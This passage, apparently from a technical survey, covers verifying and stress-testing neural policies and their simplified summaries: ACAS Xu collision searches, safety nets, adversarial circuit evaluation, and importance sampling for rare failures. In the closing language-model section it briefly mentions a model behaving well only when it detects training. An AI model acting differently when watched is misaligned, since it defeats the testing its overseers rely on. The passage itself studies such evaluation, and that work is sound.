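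Simulation also leaves most states untested. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification program for neural networks, notes that 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot prove that collision-avoidance networks are free of faults. Researchers used the program to prove properties of single decisions, for instance that a network advises a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that a safety guarantee must also account for how the aircraft move. A sensible turn can still end in a collision if later advisories undo it.

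### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that 45 such networks never let two aircraft collide. To make the task as easy as possible for the networks, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory instantly. A failure under these conditions therefore can't be attributed to the weather or a slow pilot.

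They rounded the inputs to avoid analysing the inside of the networks. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had proposed this for single decisions. If a program rounds every distance, speed and angle before passing it to the network, the network can only receive a finite number of input combinations, and a computer can try them all. This works for any kind of network, but only if it has few inputs. The number of combinations would be far too large for a network that steers by camera images.

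Bak and Tran extended the idea to whole flights and worked backwards from the collision. Searching forwards would mean following every possible encounter, most of which end safely. Their backward search, known as backward reachability, runs as follows:

1. List every way the aircraft can be in a near mid-air collision, which means less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 groups of such states.
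2. For each group, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The turn rate is constant within each second, so this calculation is exact.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states. Keep only the states in which a network would really have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, nothing leads to this group of collisions. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

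The third step restricts the search to states the aircraft could reach through a series of turns that the networks would advise. If any series of turns were allowed, the aircraft could get into any of the 1,267,200 groups.

A path found this way ends in a collision in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks and exact inputs. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, they halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or proves that the rounded system is safe. A safety proof for the rounded system does not carry over to the original networks, so it would apply to a real aircraft only if the manufacturer built in the rounding too. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier while slightly reducing performance.

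### What the search found

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying it with the original networks also produced a collision. In one case, the aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was flying too slowly to get away. In another, the aircraft had already left the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. Bak and Tran consider this case particularly concerning because the aircraft would have been safe without the system. The usual measure of collision risk compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulations, so a system can do well on it and still cause some collisions that would not have happened otherwise.

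A jump in the numerical value of an angle probably explains a third collision, at the end of a 159-second path. A few seconds before impact, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right. At the same moment, the direction to the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle's value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but a network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of the scale.

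Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the aircraft's own speed. They proved that, with finer rounding, the rounded system never collides at speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000, and they found a collision under the original networks at 964.1 feet per second.

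They then checked how many of these failures ordinary testing would have found. They ran 1.5 million simulations from random starting points under the same favourable assumptions, and repeated this 100 times. They tested aircraft at the same altitude (in-plane) separately from aircraft whose vertical separation shrinks during the encounter (out-of-plane).

| | In-plane | Out-of-plane |
|---|---|---|
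| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Roughly one collision in | 88,000 | 21 million |
| Fastest own aircraft in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision found backwards | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

A single batch of out-of-plane simulations would have found no collision about 93% of the time. The 150 million simulations of each kind also missed all the faster cases, so anyone who relied on them might have concluded that the system was safe above 500 feet per second. The rates are not forecasts for real traffic, because Bak and Tran chose all speeds and angles with equal probability.

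### Did the compression cause the collisions?

Bak and Tran do not report testing the original table in the same encounters, so their results prove that the compressed controller is dangerous, but not that it disagrees with the table when it causes a collision. The table may have some of the same faults. It had 1,472 near-collisions in simulations by Julian and colleagues, although those included sensor noise and more realistic intruders.

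The table is more likely to share some of the three collisions than others. When the slow aircraft failed to get away, the networks could not have turned it earlier because the intruder was out of range. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, and the table might well need the same change. The collision at the jump from −180 to 180 degrees seems more likely to come from compression, since sudden jumps are hard for networks to reproduce. The turn back into the intruder's path could be shared with the table or introduced by compression.

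Someone with the table could easily make the comparison by looking up its advisory for every second of a path that ends in a collision. If it matches the networks' advisory every time, the networks have copied a dangerous policy with perfect fidelity on that path. If it differs, they should rerun the encounter from the start with the table's advisories. A safe flight would show that the networks had added a dangerous action. If the rerun also ended in a collision, on a different path, correcting the disagreement would not make the aircraft safe.

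The backward search could also look for disagreements. In its third step, the program could compare the table's action with the networks' action in each earlier state and mark the states where they differ. Every path to a collision that includes a marked state would then be a candidate for a dangerous disagreement. This would narrow the search from roughly 2.4 million disagreements to the ones that can precede a collision.

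### Storing the exceptions in a table

Another approach makes disagreement impossible by keeping part of the original policy. In 2021, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposed pairing the networks with part of the table. The method divides possible encounters into boxes and uses verification programs to check whether, in each box, the networks can give an advisory that the table would not. Boxes that fail the check, or that the programs cannot settle, go into a small table called the safety net. In flight, the system uses the safety net if the current encounter lies in one of its boxes, and the networks otherwise.

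To keep the work manageable, the study fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters at the same altitude, which left 304,000 boxes. The best networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time, but less often at short range, where there is the least time to recover from a wrong turn. The safety net corrects the networks' errors, so the whole system agrees with the table throughout the boxes.

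Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applied the idea to two simplified public systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point of the original tables and stored each error.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the networks with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
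| Grid points stored as exceptions (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

With the exceptions included, W is zero at the grid points even with the simplest loss. It would be zero however poor the networks were, because worse networks only make the list of exceptions longer. For VCAS, the list makes up 99.4% of the total size, although Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the whole system from about 223 MiB to 20 MiB.

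The guarantee has limits. Between grid points, the system rounds to the nearest one, while the original table-based systems interpolate, so the two can differ there. The simplified HCAS also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which excludes the slow aircraft and fast intruders behind many of the collisions Bak and Tran found. Finally, the system reproduces the table's mistakes.

For a policy summary, the list of exceptions may be more informative than the summary. If the hospital's engineers stored the errors of summary A, the list would contain 50 states, each showing a person on the floor and a robot that keeps moving. They could read it in a few minutes and would see the fault, which isn't apparent from A's average fidelity. The list for summary B would have 30,000 entries, nearly all about pillars. But the engineers can only list exceptions in states where they have run both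 the network and the summary, and a robot with a camera has no grid of states to go through like the one for ACAS Xu.

Where a grid is impossible, it may still be possible to bound the difference between two networks. Xiang and Shao merge a network and its compressed version into one and compute how far apart their outputs can be when both receive the same input. If the outputs are action scores, no score differs by more than e, and the original network's best action leads the others by more than 2e, then the compressed network must choose the same action. The bound cannot rule out a disagreement in states with a smaller lead, so those need further checking. They may include dangerous states, because a robot that does not recognise a danger may well give "forward" and "stop" almost equal scores.

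### The worst inputs for a simplified language model

Researchers also simplify language models by picking out a circuit, the small group of components that seems to perform a particular task. Like a policy summary, a circuit is supposed to match the full model's output, and researchers have mostly tested this on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their models.

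The first circuit has to supply the recipient's name in sentences where two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The second completes a phrase such as "the war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a number greater than 41. The third works on descriptions of Python functions and supplies the name of the next parameter to describe.

To run a circuit without the influence of the model's other components, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso fed those components a different text of the same kind. They paired each of 1,000 test inputs with each of 1,000 replacement texts and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions for all one million pairs.

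| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Recipient's name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Even the mean scores are high. If a model is certain of the next word, a divergence of 5.15 (in natural logarithms) means the circuit gives that word a probability of only 0.6%. The test was harsher than earlier researchers' tests because it combined inputs and replacement texts freely. In the original data for the name task, by contrast, the two texts differed only in the names.

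The ranking was most useful for showing what the worst inputs had in common. In the task of predicting the recipient's name, they often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only when the text mentions something romantic. If so, the circuit leaves out a mechanism that most test sentences don't activate. The data contained only eight different objects, so there may be other failures of this kind. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same replacement text, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" although the word did not appear in the actual input.

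The choice of loss matters in the number task. In the ten worst cases by divergence, the circuit's most likely answer still matched the model's. The divergence was high because the starting year ended in a number such as 94, which leaves few correct answers, while the replacement text ended in 01, which allows almost any. A researcher who cared only about the final answer would count none of these ten cases as errors.

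These maxima come from samples, so they are lower limits on W. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead calculate how many independent samples are needed to put an upper limit on a percentile. For the 99.9th percentile, 31,236 samples give 99.9% confidence. But such a limit doesn't constrain the remaining 0.1% of cases. The 50 states in which the hospital robot drives at someone make up 0.005% of its rounds, so the disagreement in all of them could exceed the limit.

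### Guarantees for discrete latent models

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee for the finished summary. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) compress an agent's surroundings as well as its policy. An encoder turns each state into a latent state, a code of 9 to 16 bits, so there are between 512 and 65,536 latent states. The method then learns how likely each action is to lead from one latent state to another, and it learns a distilled policy that chooses actions using only the latent state. The resulting model is small enough for a verification program to compute how likely the distilled policy is to reach a failure, such as a fall down the stairs.

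The guarantee limits how far this computed probability is from the real one:

E |Q(s, a) − Q̄(s̄, a)| ≤ γ · L / (1 − γ)

Here Q is the discounted probability of reaching a failure in the real environment after action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight of a failure falls with time. Q̄ is the same quantity as Q in the latent model, where s̄ is the code for s. L is the transition loss, the average error in predicting the next latent state. E is the average over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy controls the agent for a long time.

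Both sides of the formula concern the distilled policy, so the bound limits how wrong the latent model can be about that policy, but not how far the policy differs from the original network. Delgrange and colleagues compared the policy with the network only by running both, and found that the distilled policies eventually earned similar returns. Like the proofs about VIPER's trees, the guarantee does not apply while the original network is choosing the actions.

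The bound also limits only the average gap, which is much weaker than limiting the worst case. If γ is 0.9 and L is 0.001, the average gap is at most 0.009. The latent model could still give a failure probability of 0 where the real one is 1 in up to 0.9% of steps. If the robot meets a person on the floor in 0.005% of its steps and hits them every time, a latent model that predicts no collisions there would add only 0.00005 to the average gap.

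Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual states. It applies to any two states s₁ and s₂ that share a code:

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ γ · L / (1 − γ) · (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂))

V is the discounted probability of failure from a state, and ξ is the share of time the distilled policy spends in that state. Suppose the encoder gives the same code to a person on the floor and a bag on the floor, and the robot meets each once in 10,000 steps. With the same γ and L, the guarantee limits the difference between the two states' failure probabilities to 0.009 × 20,000, or 180. Probabilities never differ by more than 1, so this limit is useless, and it gets looser as states get rarer. To bring it below 1 in this example, L would have to be less than about 0.0000056.

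L was much larger in the experiments by Delgrange and colleagues. On five standard control tasks, including cart-pole and LunarLander, their estimate of the transition loss settled between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs. With a loss of 0.2, even the bound on the average gap is below 1 only if γ is less than about 0.83. At that discount, a failure ten steps away counts for less than a sixth as much as an immediate one. Their estimate is an upper limit, and the true loss is often lower. Measuring it to within 0.01 takes about 33,400 steps at their confidence level of 99.5%, but a margin of 0.01 is far too wide for a state that comes up once in 10,000 steps.

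Earlier work defined the losses over the entire state space, which would come closer to a worst-case guarantee. Delgrange and colleagues think such losses are often infeasible to measure. They chose the average over visited states because an agent can estimate it by running.

Two other features of the method do protect rare states. The first is a set of labels, such as "failure", that the code must preserve exactly, so two states with different labels never share a code, however rare they are. If the hospital labelled every state with a person in the robot's path, the encoder could not give a person on the floor the same code as a bag. The distilled policy might still choose the wrong action, but the latent model could represent the consequences of the two cases separately.

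The second is how the method selects training examples. One version picks a recorded step more often if its latent state has come up less often, so the encoder sees more unusual situations. When Delgrange and colleagues instead drew all recorded cart-pole steps with equal probability, the encoder ended up using only two latent states for the whole task.

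## Estimating how often a rare disagreement occurs

A search or a proof can show that a dangerous disagreement exists, but not whether the hospital robot will encounter it every week or once in ten years. For summary A, which misses 50 dangerous actions in a million states, the rate is 0.00005. The engineers don't know this rate, so they have to estimate it.

If they had a record of all one million states and a program that recognised dangerous actions, they could check every state. They need to sample when each check takes a lot of work, for instance because someone has to stage the scene in a simulator or judge from a video whether the robot's action was dangerous.

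### Counting events in a random sample

If a missed dangerous action has probability p, the chance of finding none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. Engineers who find no event in n draws can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n. A sample of 1,000 states with no event only shows that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which is 60 times A's actual rate. Lowering the limit to A's rate of 0.005% takes 60,000 states without an event.

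Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients, and warns that seeing no cases does not prove a treatment harmless. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The hospital's engineers should likewise ask how thoroughly collisions were recorded, since an unrecorded collision counts as a safe state.

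For samples that contain failures, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit on the failure rate based on exact binomial probabilities. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it at 90% confidence to decide whether a trained agent is fit for deployment. At that confidence level, the limit is about 2.3/n for a sample of size n with no failures. In a simulated car task, one agent was rejected because its limit exceeded the permitted threshold.

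Estimating the rate takes more data than limiting it. The relative standard error of a plain count is

√((1 − p) / (n · p)) ≈ 1 / √(n · p)

where n · p is the expected number of events. An error of 30% requires about 11 events, and at a rate of 0.00005 it takes about 220,000 states to collect them. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives a more extreme case: estimating a probability of one in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion draws.

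These formulas assume independent draws, but successive states of one episode are not independent. If the robot takes ten steps towards each person it hits, one encounter produces ten missed dangerous actions. A recording of 220,000 consecutive steps would contain 11 of these actions on average, but only about one encounter, and a third of such recordings would contain none. For the same precision, the engineers would need ten times as many steps, or they could take one random state from each of 220,000 separate episodes.

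The problem remains even when states are drawn at random from an existing record. If A's 50 errors came from five encounters, a large enough sample would give the rate in that record very precisely. But an estimate of next year's rate in the hospital would still be based on five encounters and have a relative error of about 45%.

### Drawing hazard states more often

Importance sampling saves draws by taking most of them from places where the event is likely, then correcting for the distortion. Let m(s) be 1 if the summary misses a dangerous action in state s, and 0 otherwise. With d(s) as the visited-state distribution, the rate of missed dangerous actions is

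R = Σ d(s) · m(s)

Now let q(s) be another distribution, called the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(s) changes nothing:

R = Σ q(s) · [d(s) / q(s)] · m(s)

The right-hand side is an average over states drawn from q, in which each event counts with the weight w(s) = d(s) / q(s). The engineers can therefore draw n states from q and compute

R̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(sᵢ) · m(sᵢ)

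On average, R̂ equals R for any proposal that gives every possible event some chance of being drawn.

In the running example, 100 of the robot's million states are hazard states. Suppose a detector identifies them, and the engineers take half their draws from them and half from the other 999,900 states. Each hazard state then has a probability of 0.5 / 100 = 0.005 instead of one in a million, so its weight is 0.000001 / 0.005 = 0.0002. The summary misses a dangerous action in half of the hazard states, so a quarter of all draws find a missed dangerous action. The estimate averages 0.25 × 0.0002 = 0.00005, which is the correct rate.

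The relative standard error is now √(0.75 / (0.25 · n)), or √(3/n). It falls to 30% at about 33 draws, compared with 220,000 for plain sampling. The engineers also need to know how common hazard states are, because any error in that figure carries over directly to the estimate. They can measure that frequency by running the detector on the whole record, without staging any scenes.

An ideal proposal would draw only missed dangerous actions, in proportion to how often they occur. Every draw would then give exactly R, so one draw would be enough. Owen notes that nobody can build this proposal, because its weights depend on R, the number being estimated.

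### When the detector overlooks half the events

Suppose the detector flags only 75 of the 100 hazard states. It flags the 50 in which the robot stops and 25 of the 50 with a person on the floor. In the other 25, a blanket covers the person and the detector classifies the scene as an ordinary corridor. The engineers again draw half their samples from flagged states.

With 1,000 draws, about 167 events will occur, each with a weight of 0.00015, giving an estimate of 0.000025, half the true rate. The spread of the results suggests a relative error of only 7%, so there is no sign that the estimate is wrong.

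The formula is still unbiased, because the 25 overlooked states are among the unflagged ones and can be drawn. But 1,000 draws have only a 1.2% chance of including one. If one is drawn, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to roughly 40 times the true rate. The average over many repetitions is correct because a few large overestimates balance many underestimates. The engineers run the test only once, so they will almost certainly get an underestimate.

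*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple bell curve to prove that importance sampling can greatly underestimate a failure probability without visible warning. In the example, a standard normal variable counts as a failure if it is above 4 or below −3. The true failure probability is about 0.0014, nearly all of it from the lower end. An engineer who knows only about the upper end might draw from a bell curve centred on 4. About half of these draws are failures and their weights look well behaved, but the estimate settles at 0.00003, about 44 times too low. A draw below −3 would reveal the mistake, but it occurs only about once in 800 billion draws.

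According to *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025), a sample that is too small in such cases either contains no events or gives the probability of a smaller event inside the one of interest. In the hospital, the smaller event is a missed dangerous action that the detector flagged. The sample size needed to estimate the full event's probability accurately grows exponentially with the divergence between the proposal and the true distribution of failures.

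Checking the sample variance is not a reliable way to tell whether an importance sampling estimate has converged. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that for any chosen tolerance, the estimate will probably pass this check by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however badly the proposal distribution suits the problem.

Adjusting the proposal distribution to the failures found so far can make the estimate worse. Owen shows this for the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves the proposal towards the failures in the latest sample. In one example, a failure occurs when either of two independent variables exceeds 6. The proposal moves towards only one of these two kinds of failure, and the estimate is about half the true probability.

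Arief and colleagues suggest estimating an upper limit on the failure rate instead. They train a classifier to draw a boundary that encloses every failure, along with some safe cases, and then estimate the probability of everything inside it. This is guaranteed to give an upper limit only if any case more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That is plausible for a robot's speed, but there is no obvious sense in which a person under a blanket is more extreme than a person sitting up.

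### Weight variance and effective sample size

Unequal weights reduce precision because a few heavy draws can dominate the total. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would give the same precision. It equals n if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single draw has nearly all the weight.

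Owen illustrates it with a ten-task software project that should take about 18 days on average, and asks how likely it is to take more than 70. Quadrupling the average length of every task made long projects common, but 10,000 simulations had an effective sample size of only 4.9, and one had 43% of the weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks that directly delay the whole project. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling.

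The effective sample size exposed a bad proposal here, but it would not help the hospital. With 1,000 draws, it is about 500 whether the detector finds all the people on the floor or only half of them, because the formula uses only the weights and ignores which draws were events. Applied to the events alone, the formula gives about 250 for the good detector and 167 for the bad one, and both seem high enough. The bad detector's figure drops from 167 to about 1 only when a draw happens to include a person under a blanket.

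A defensive mixture limits how much a bad detector can increase the variance. It takes a fixed share α of the draws from the ordinary distribution d and the rest from the special proposal, so no weight can exceed 1/α. For a rare event, the variance is then at most about 1/α times that of plain sampling with the same number of draws. If α is one half, the engineers would need at most about twice as many draws as with plain sampling for the same precision, however bad their detector is.

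When the weights are limited, one can also prove a bound on the failure rate from a finite sample. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this for sets of starting states from which a controller is supposed to stay safe. Its method learns which part of the set is prone to failure, samples that part more heavily, and uses a defensive mixture to keep the weights bounded.

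A valid bound has to allow for events the sample could have missed. The simplest way to do this is for the hospital to report flagged and unflagged states separately. After 1,000 draws, the engineers would report a rate of about 0.000025 from flagged states. Their 500 draws from unflagged states contained no event, so the rate there could be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. That is 120 times the true total of 0.00005, and lowering the bound to that level would take 60,000 unflagged draws without an event. Importance sampling reduces the number of draws needed to measure the hazards the detector recognises, but ruling out the others takes as many draws as before.

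### Learning from earlier checkpoints

The hospital's detector looks for people, but for many agents nobody knows in advance which situations are dangerous. A program can't learn to recognize them from the finished agent if that agent almost never fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) solved this by having the program learn from the agent's training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often.

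They tested two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated human body standing and failed if the head dropped below 0.7 metres. The tester chooses only the starting condition x, either the shape of the track or the body's initial pose. Chance determines the rest, so the same start may lead to failure in one episode and not in the next.

For every training episode, the researchers recorded the starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise was added to the actions, and whether the agent failed. They left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed constantly. A predictor trained on these records then gave f(x), the estimated probability that the final agent fails from starting condition x, without any new episodes. The final agent trained to stand fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, and its training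 had taken fewer than 300,000, so its failures alone would have been far too rare to learn from.

To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest f(x), and repeated this until the agent failed.

To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling with the proposal

q(x) = d(x) · √f(x) / Σ d(x′) · √f(x′)

where d is now the ordinary distribution of starting conditions and the sum runs over all of them. The square root follows from minimising the variance, which depends on the sum of d(x)² · f(x) / q(x). If the proposal used f itself, a start that leads to failure one time in 100 would be drawn a hundredth as often as an equally common start that always does, and its few failures would have very large weights. With the square root, it is drawn a tenth as often. If chance plays no part, f is always 0 or 1 and the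 square root makes no difference.

To draw from q, a program picks a random start and accepts it with probability √f(x). Only the relative sizes of the predictions matter, so a predictor that overestimates the danger of every start by a factor of ten leads to the same proposal.

The table shows how many episodes were needed with random starts and with the predictor. The search figures are medians over five agents. For the failure rate, the goal was to estimate it within a factor of three of the true value, with 95% confidence.

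| | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The time saved was smaller because the predictor had to be trained. For the standing agent, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes of training.

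The method helped much less with estimating the rate than with finding a failure, with reductions of about 14 and 34 times. A search can stop at the first failure, even if it only looks at one kind, but an estimate has to include all kinds in the right proportions or it will be too low, as the hospital's was. Uesato and colleagues could confirm that their estimates were not too low, because they had measured the true rates with 5 million driving episodes and 20 million standing episodes. A developer who needs importance sampling because they can't run that many episodes can't make that comparison.

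They also compared 50 checkpoints of the standing agent, saved at even intervals after the early part of training. In 500,000 total episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the results gave no way to choose among them. If each checkpoint received an equal share of 10,000 episodes, one that never failed could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.03%. Testing with the predictor quickly exposed the weak checkpoints and led to a choice more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the last checkpoint would have been a poor choice.

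The same approach could work for policy summaries. A summary can miss a dangerous action only where the policy takes one, so a proposal distribution that covers all the policy's failures also covers every dangerous action the summary misses. The hospital could train a predictor on collisions from the robot's earlier checkpoints, use it to sample scenes, and count how often summary A failed to predict the collision. For dangerous actions that the summary predicts but the policy doesn't take, the engineers would need a predictor trained on the summary's own failures.

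### Do weaker agents fail in the same ways?

The method relies on the assumption that weaker versions of an agent fail in situations related to those where the final version fails. Suppose the hospital robot's early checkpoints mostly bumped into trolleys, and it learned to squeeze past people on the floor only in the last stage of training, when the developers increased the reward for speed. The training records would contain hardly any collisions with people. If the predictor gave these scenes a failure probability of 0.0001, the proposal would draw them a hundredth as often as equally common scenes with a predicted probability of 1, and a small sample would probably contain none.

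Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe some safeguards. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the danger, which is the safer error. For the standing agent, they used a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to starts unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside and using the sampling result if it includes several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

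Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption directly in *DreamTest*. They reran cases from the training records with the final agents for parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright and driving a small car called DonkeyCar. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts and failure rates.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
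| Failed in training, passed with final agent | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passed in training, failed with final agent | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Outcomes that changed | 2.0% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Final agent's failures recorded as passes | about 30% | about 57% | about 44% |

More than half of the cases the final humanoid agent failed had been passes in training. The share of changed outcomes across all cases is small because most cases pass both times. Some outcomes probably changed by chance, since each case was run only once with the final agent. Even so, replaying old failures would be a poor way to estimate the new failure rate.

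A predictor can still work if difficult situations stay difficult, even when individual outcomes change. Xu and colleagues measured how well predictors trained on the old records ranked the final agents' failures, using the average precision over all cut-offs. A random ranking scores the same as the failure rate. A simple classifier trained only on starting configurations and outcomes scored 0.061 for parking (failure rate 1.4%), 0.149 for the humanoid (6.6%) and 0.235 for DonkeyCar (12.8%). So the old failures help predict the new ones, but for the humanoid and DonkeyCar the ranking was only about twice as good as chance.

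### Testing methods since 2018

DreamTest improves on such classifiers by simulating whole episodes. It learns a model of the agent and its surroundings from the observations and actions at every step of training. Given a new configuration, it simulates several possible episodes and combines their predicted outcomes into a failure score. This raised the precision scores to 0.120, 0.198 and 0.422. For DonkeyCar, most of the advantage disappeared when Xu and colleagues kept the learned model but skipped the simulated episodes.

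They then let each method propose 50 configurations and counted the failures that were not already in the training records. The best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 for parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for DonkeyCar over ten runs. The best competing methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the humanoid difference was not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one for parking and fewer than one for DonkeyCar.

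Raw failure counts can be misleading. A genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest and started from known DonkeyCar failures produced 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of recorded ones. Nearly all the rest belonged to one type of behaviour. Ranking 3,000 fresh configurations found more new failures, and they were more varied.

*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that differ from the ones the predictor learned from. The method starts with a predictor trained on a substitute agent and corrects it as results come in from the real one. It retrains the predictor when many tests can be run, and otherwise adjusts only how much weight the predictor gives to several existing models. A fixed share of the tests comes from the natural distribution of situations, which guarantees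 that testing will eventually reach every failure, though this can take a long time. In the hospital example, reaching the first person under a blanket would take an average of 80,000 draws.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out that Uesato and colleagues' method is also limited because it controls only a few fixed parameters of each episode. A robot may start in an empty corridor and meet someone 400 steps later, so a tester may want to influence what happens along the way. This is difficult because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. If each of 1,000 events is 1% more likely in reality than under the proposal, the episode's weight is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000.

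The 2022 paper trains proposals by reinforcement learning and combines several of them to cover different kinds of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) makes the proposal depend on the current state, so the sampling can be changed when an accident is close and left alone for the rest of the episode. On four simulated systems, this method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than plain sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce varied and realistic failures for a self-driving car at a four-way intersection, starting from any traffic situation.

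Since 2018, researchers have made clearer progress in finding failures than in estimating how often they occur. DreamTest's scores rank configurations but are not probabilities, because Xu and colleagues trained the model on data in which failures were overrepresented. Their final agents failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of cases, far more often than Uesato and colleagues' standing agent, which fell once in 110,000 episodes. About 800 random tests are enough to estimate a 1.4% failure rate with a 30% error, so these results don't show how well the method would work on failures as rare as the hospital robot's.

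## Rare language-model outputs over random inputs

A language model is a policy too. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. If it always outputs the token with the highest logit, it is as deterministic as the hospital robot's network, and an output can be rare only because the inputs that trigger it are rare. (Most chatbots add a second source of rare outputs by choosing among the tokens at random.)

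### The one-in-a-billion token

In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published a study of this case for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the quantity they wanted to estimate:

R(t) = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D

Here D is a stated distribution of random inputs, M(x) is the model's top choice after input x, and t is the target token. The chosen targets had rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method got roughly the computing time needed to run the model 65,536 times. With that much computing time, plain sampling would find a one-in-100,000 token about half the time and a one-in-a-billion token about once in 15,000 attempts of that size.

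ARC gives three reasons to care about such small rates. A deployed model may process far more inputs than it did in training, so an event too rare to appear in training can still happen. The mix of inputs may also change, making the event more common. Finally, a model might behave well only when it detects signs that it is being trained. Developers could test for this with a distribution broad enough to include, with tiny probability, anything the model might encounter in use.

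### Comparing a summary's rate with the model's

Suppose someone summarises a language model by a small set of rules that predict its next token. The rules are cheap to run, so an engineer can measure how often they predict t by trying them on billions of random inputs. The engineer can then compare the two rates on a logarithmic scale:

G = log₁₀ R_model(t) − log₁₀ R_summary(t)

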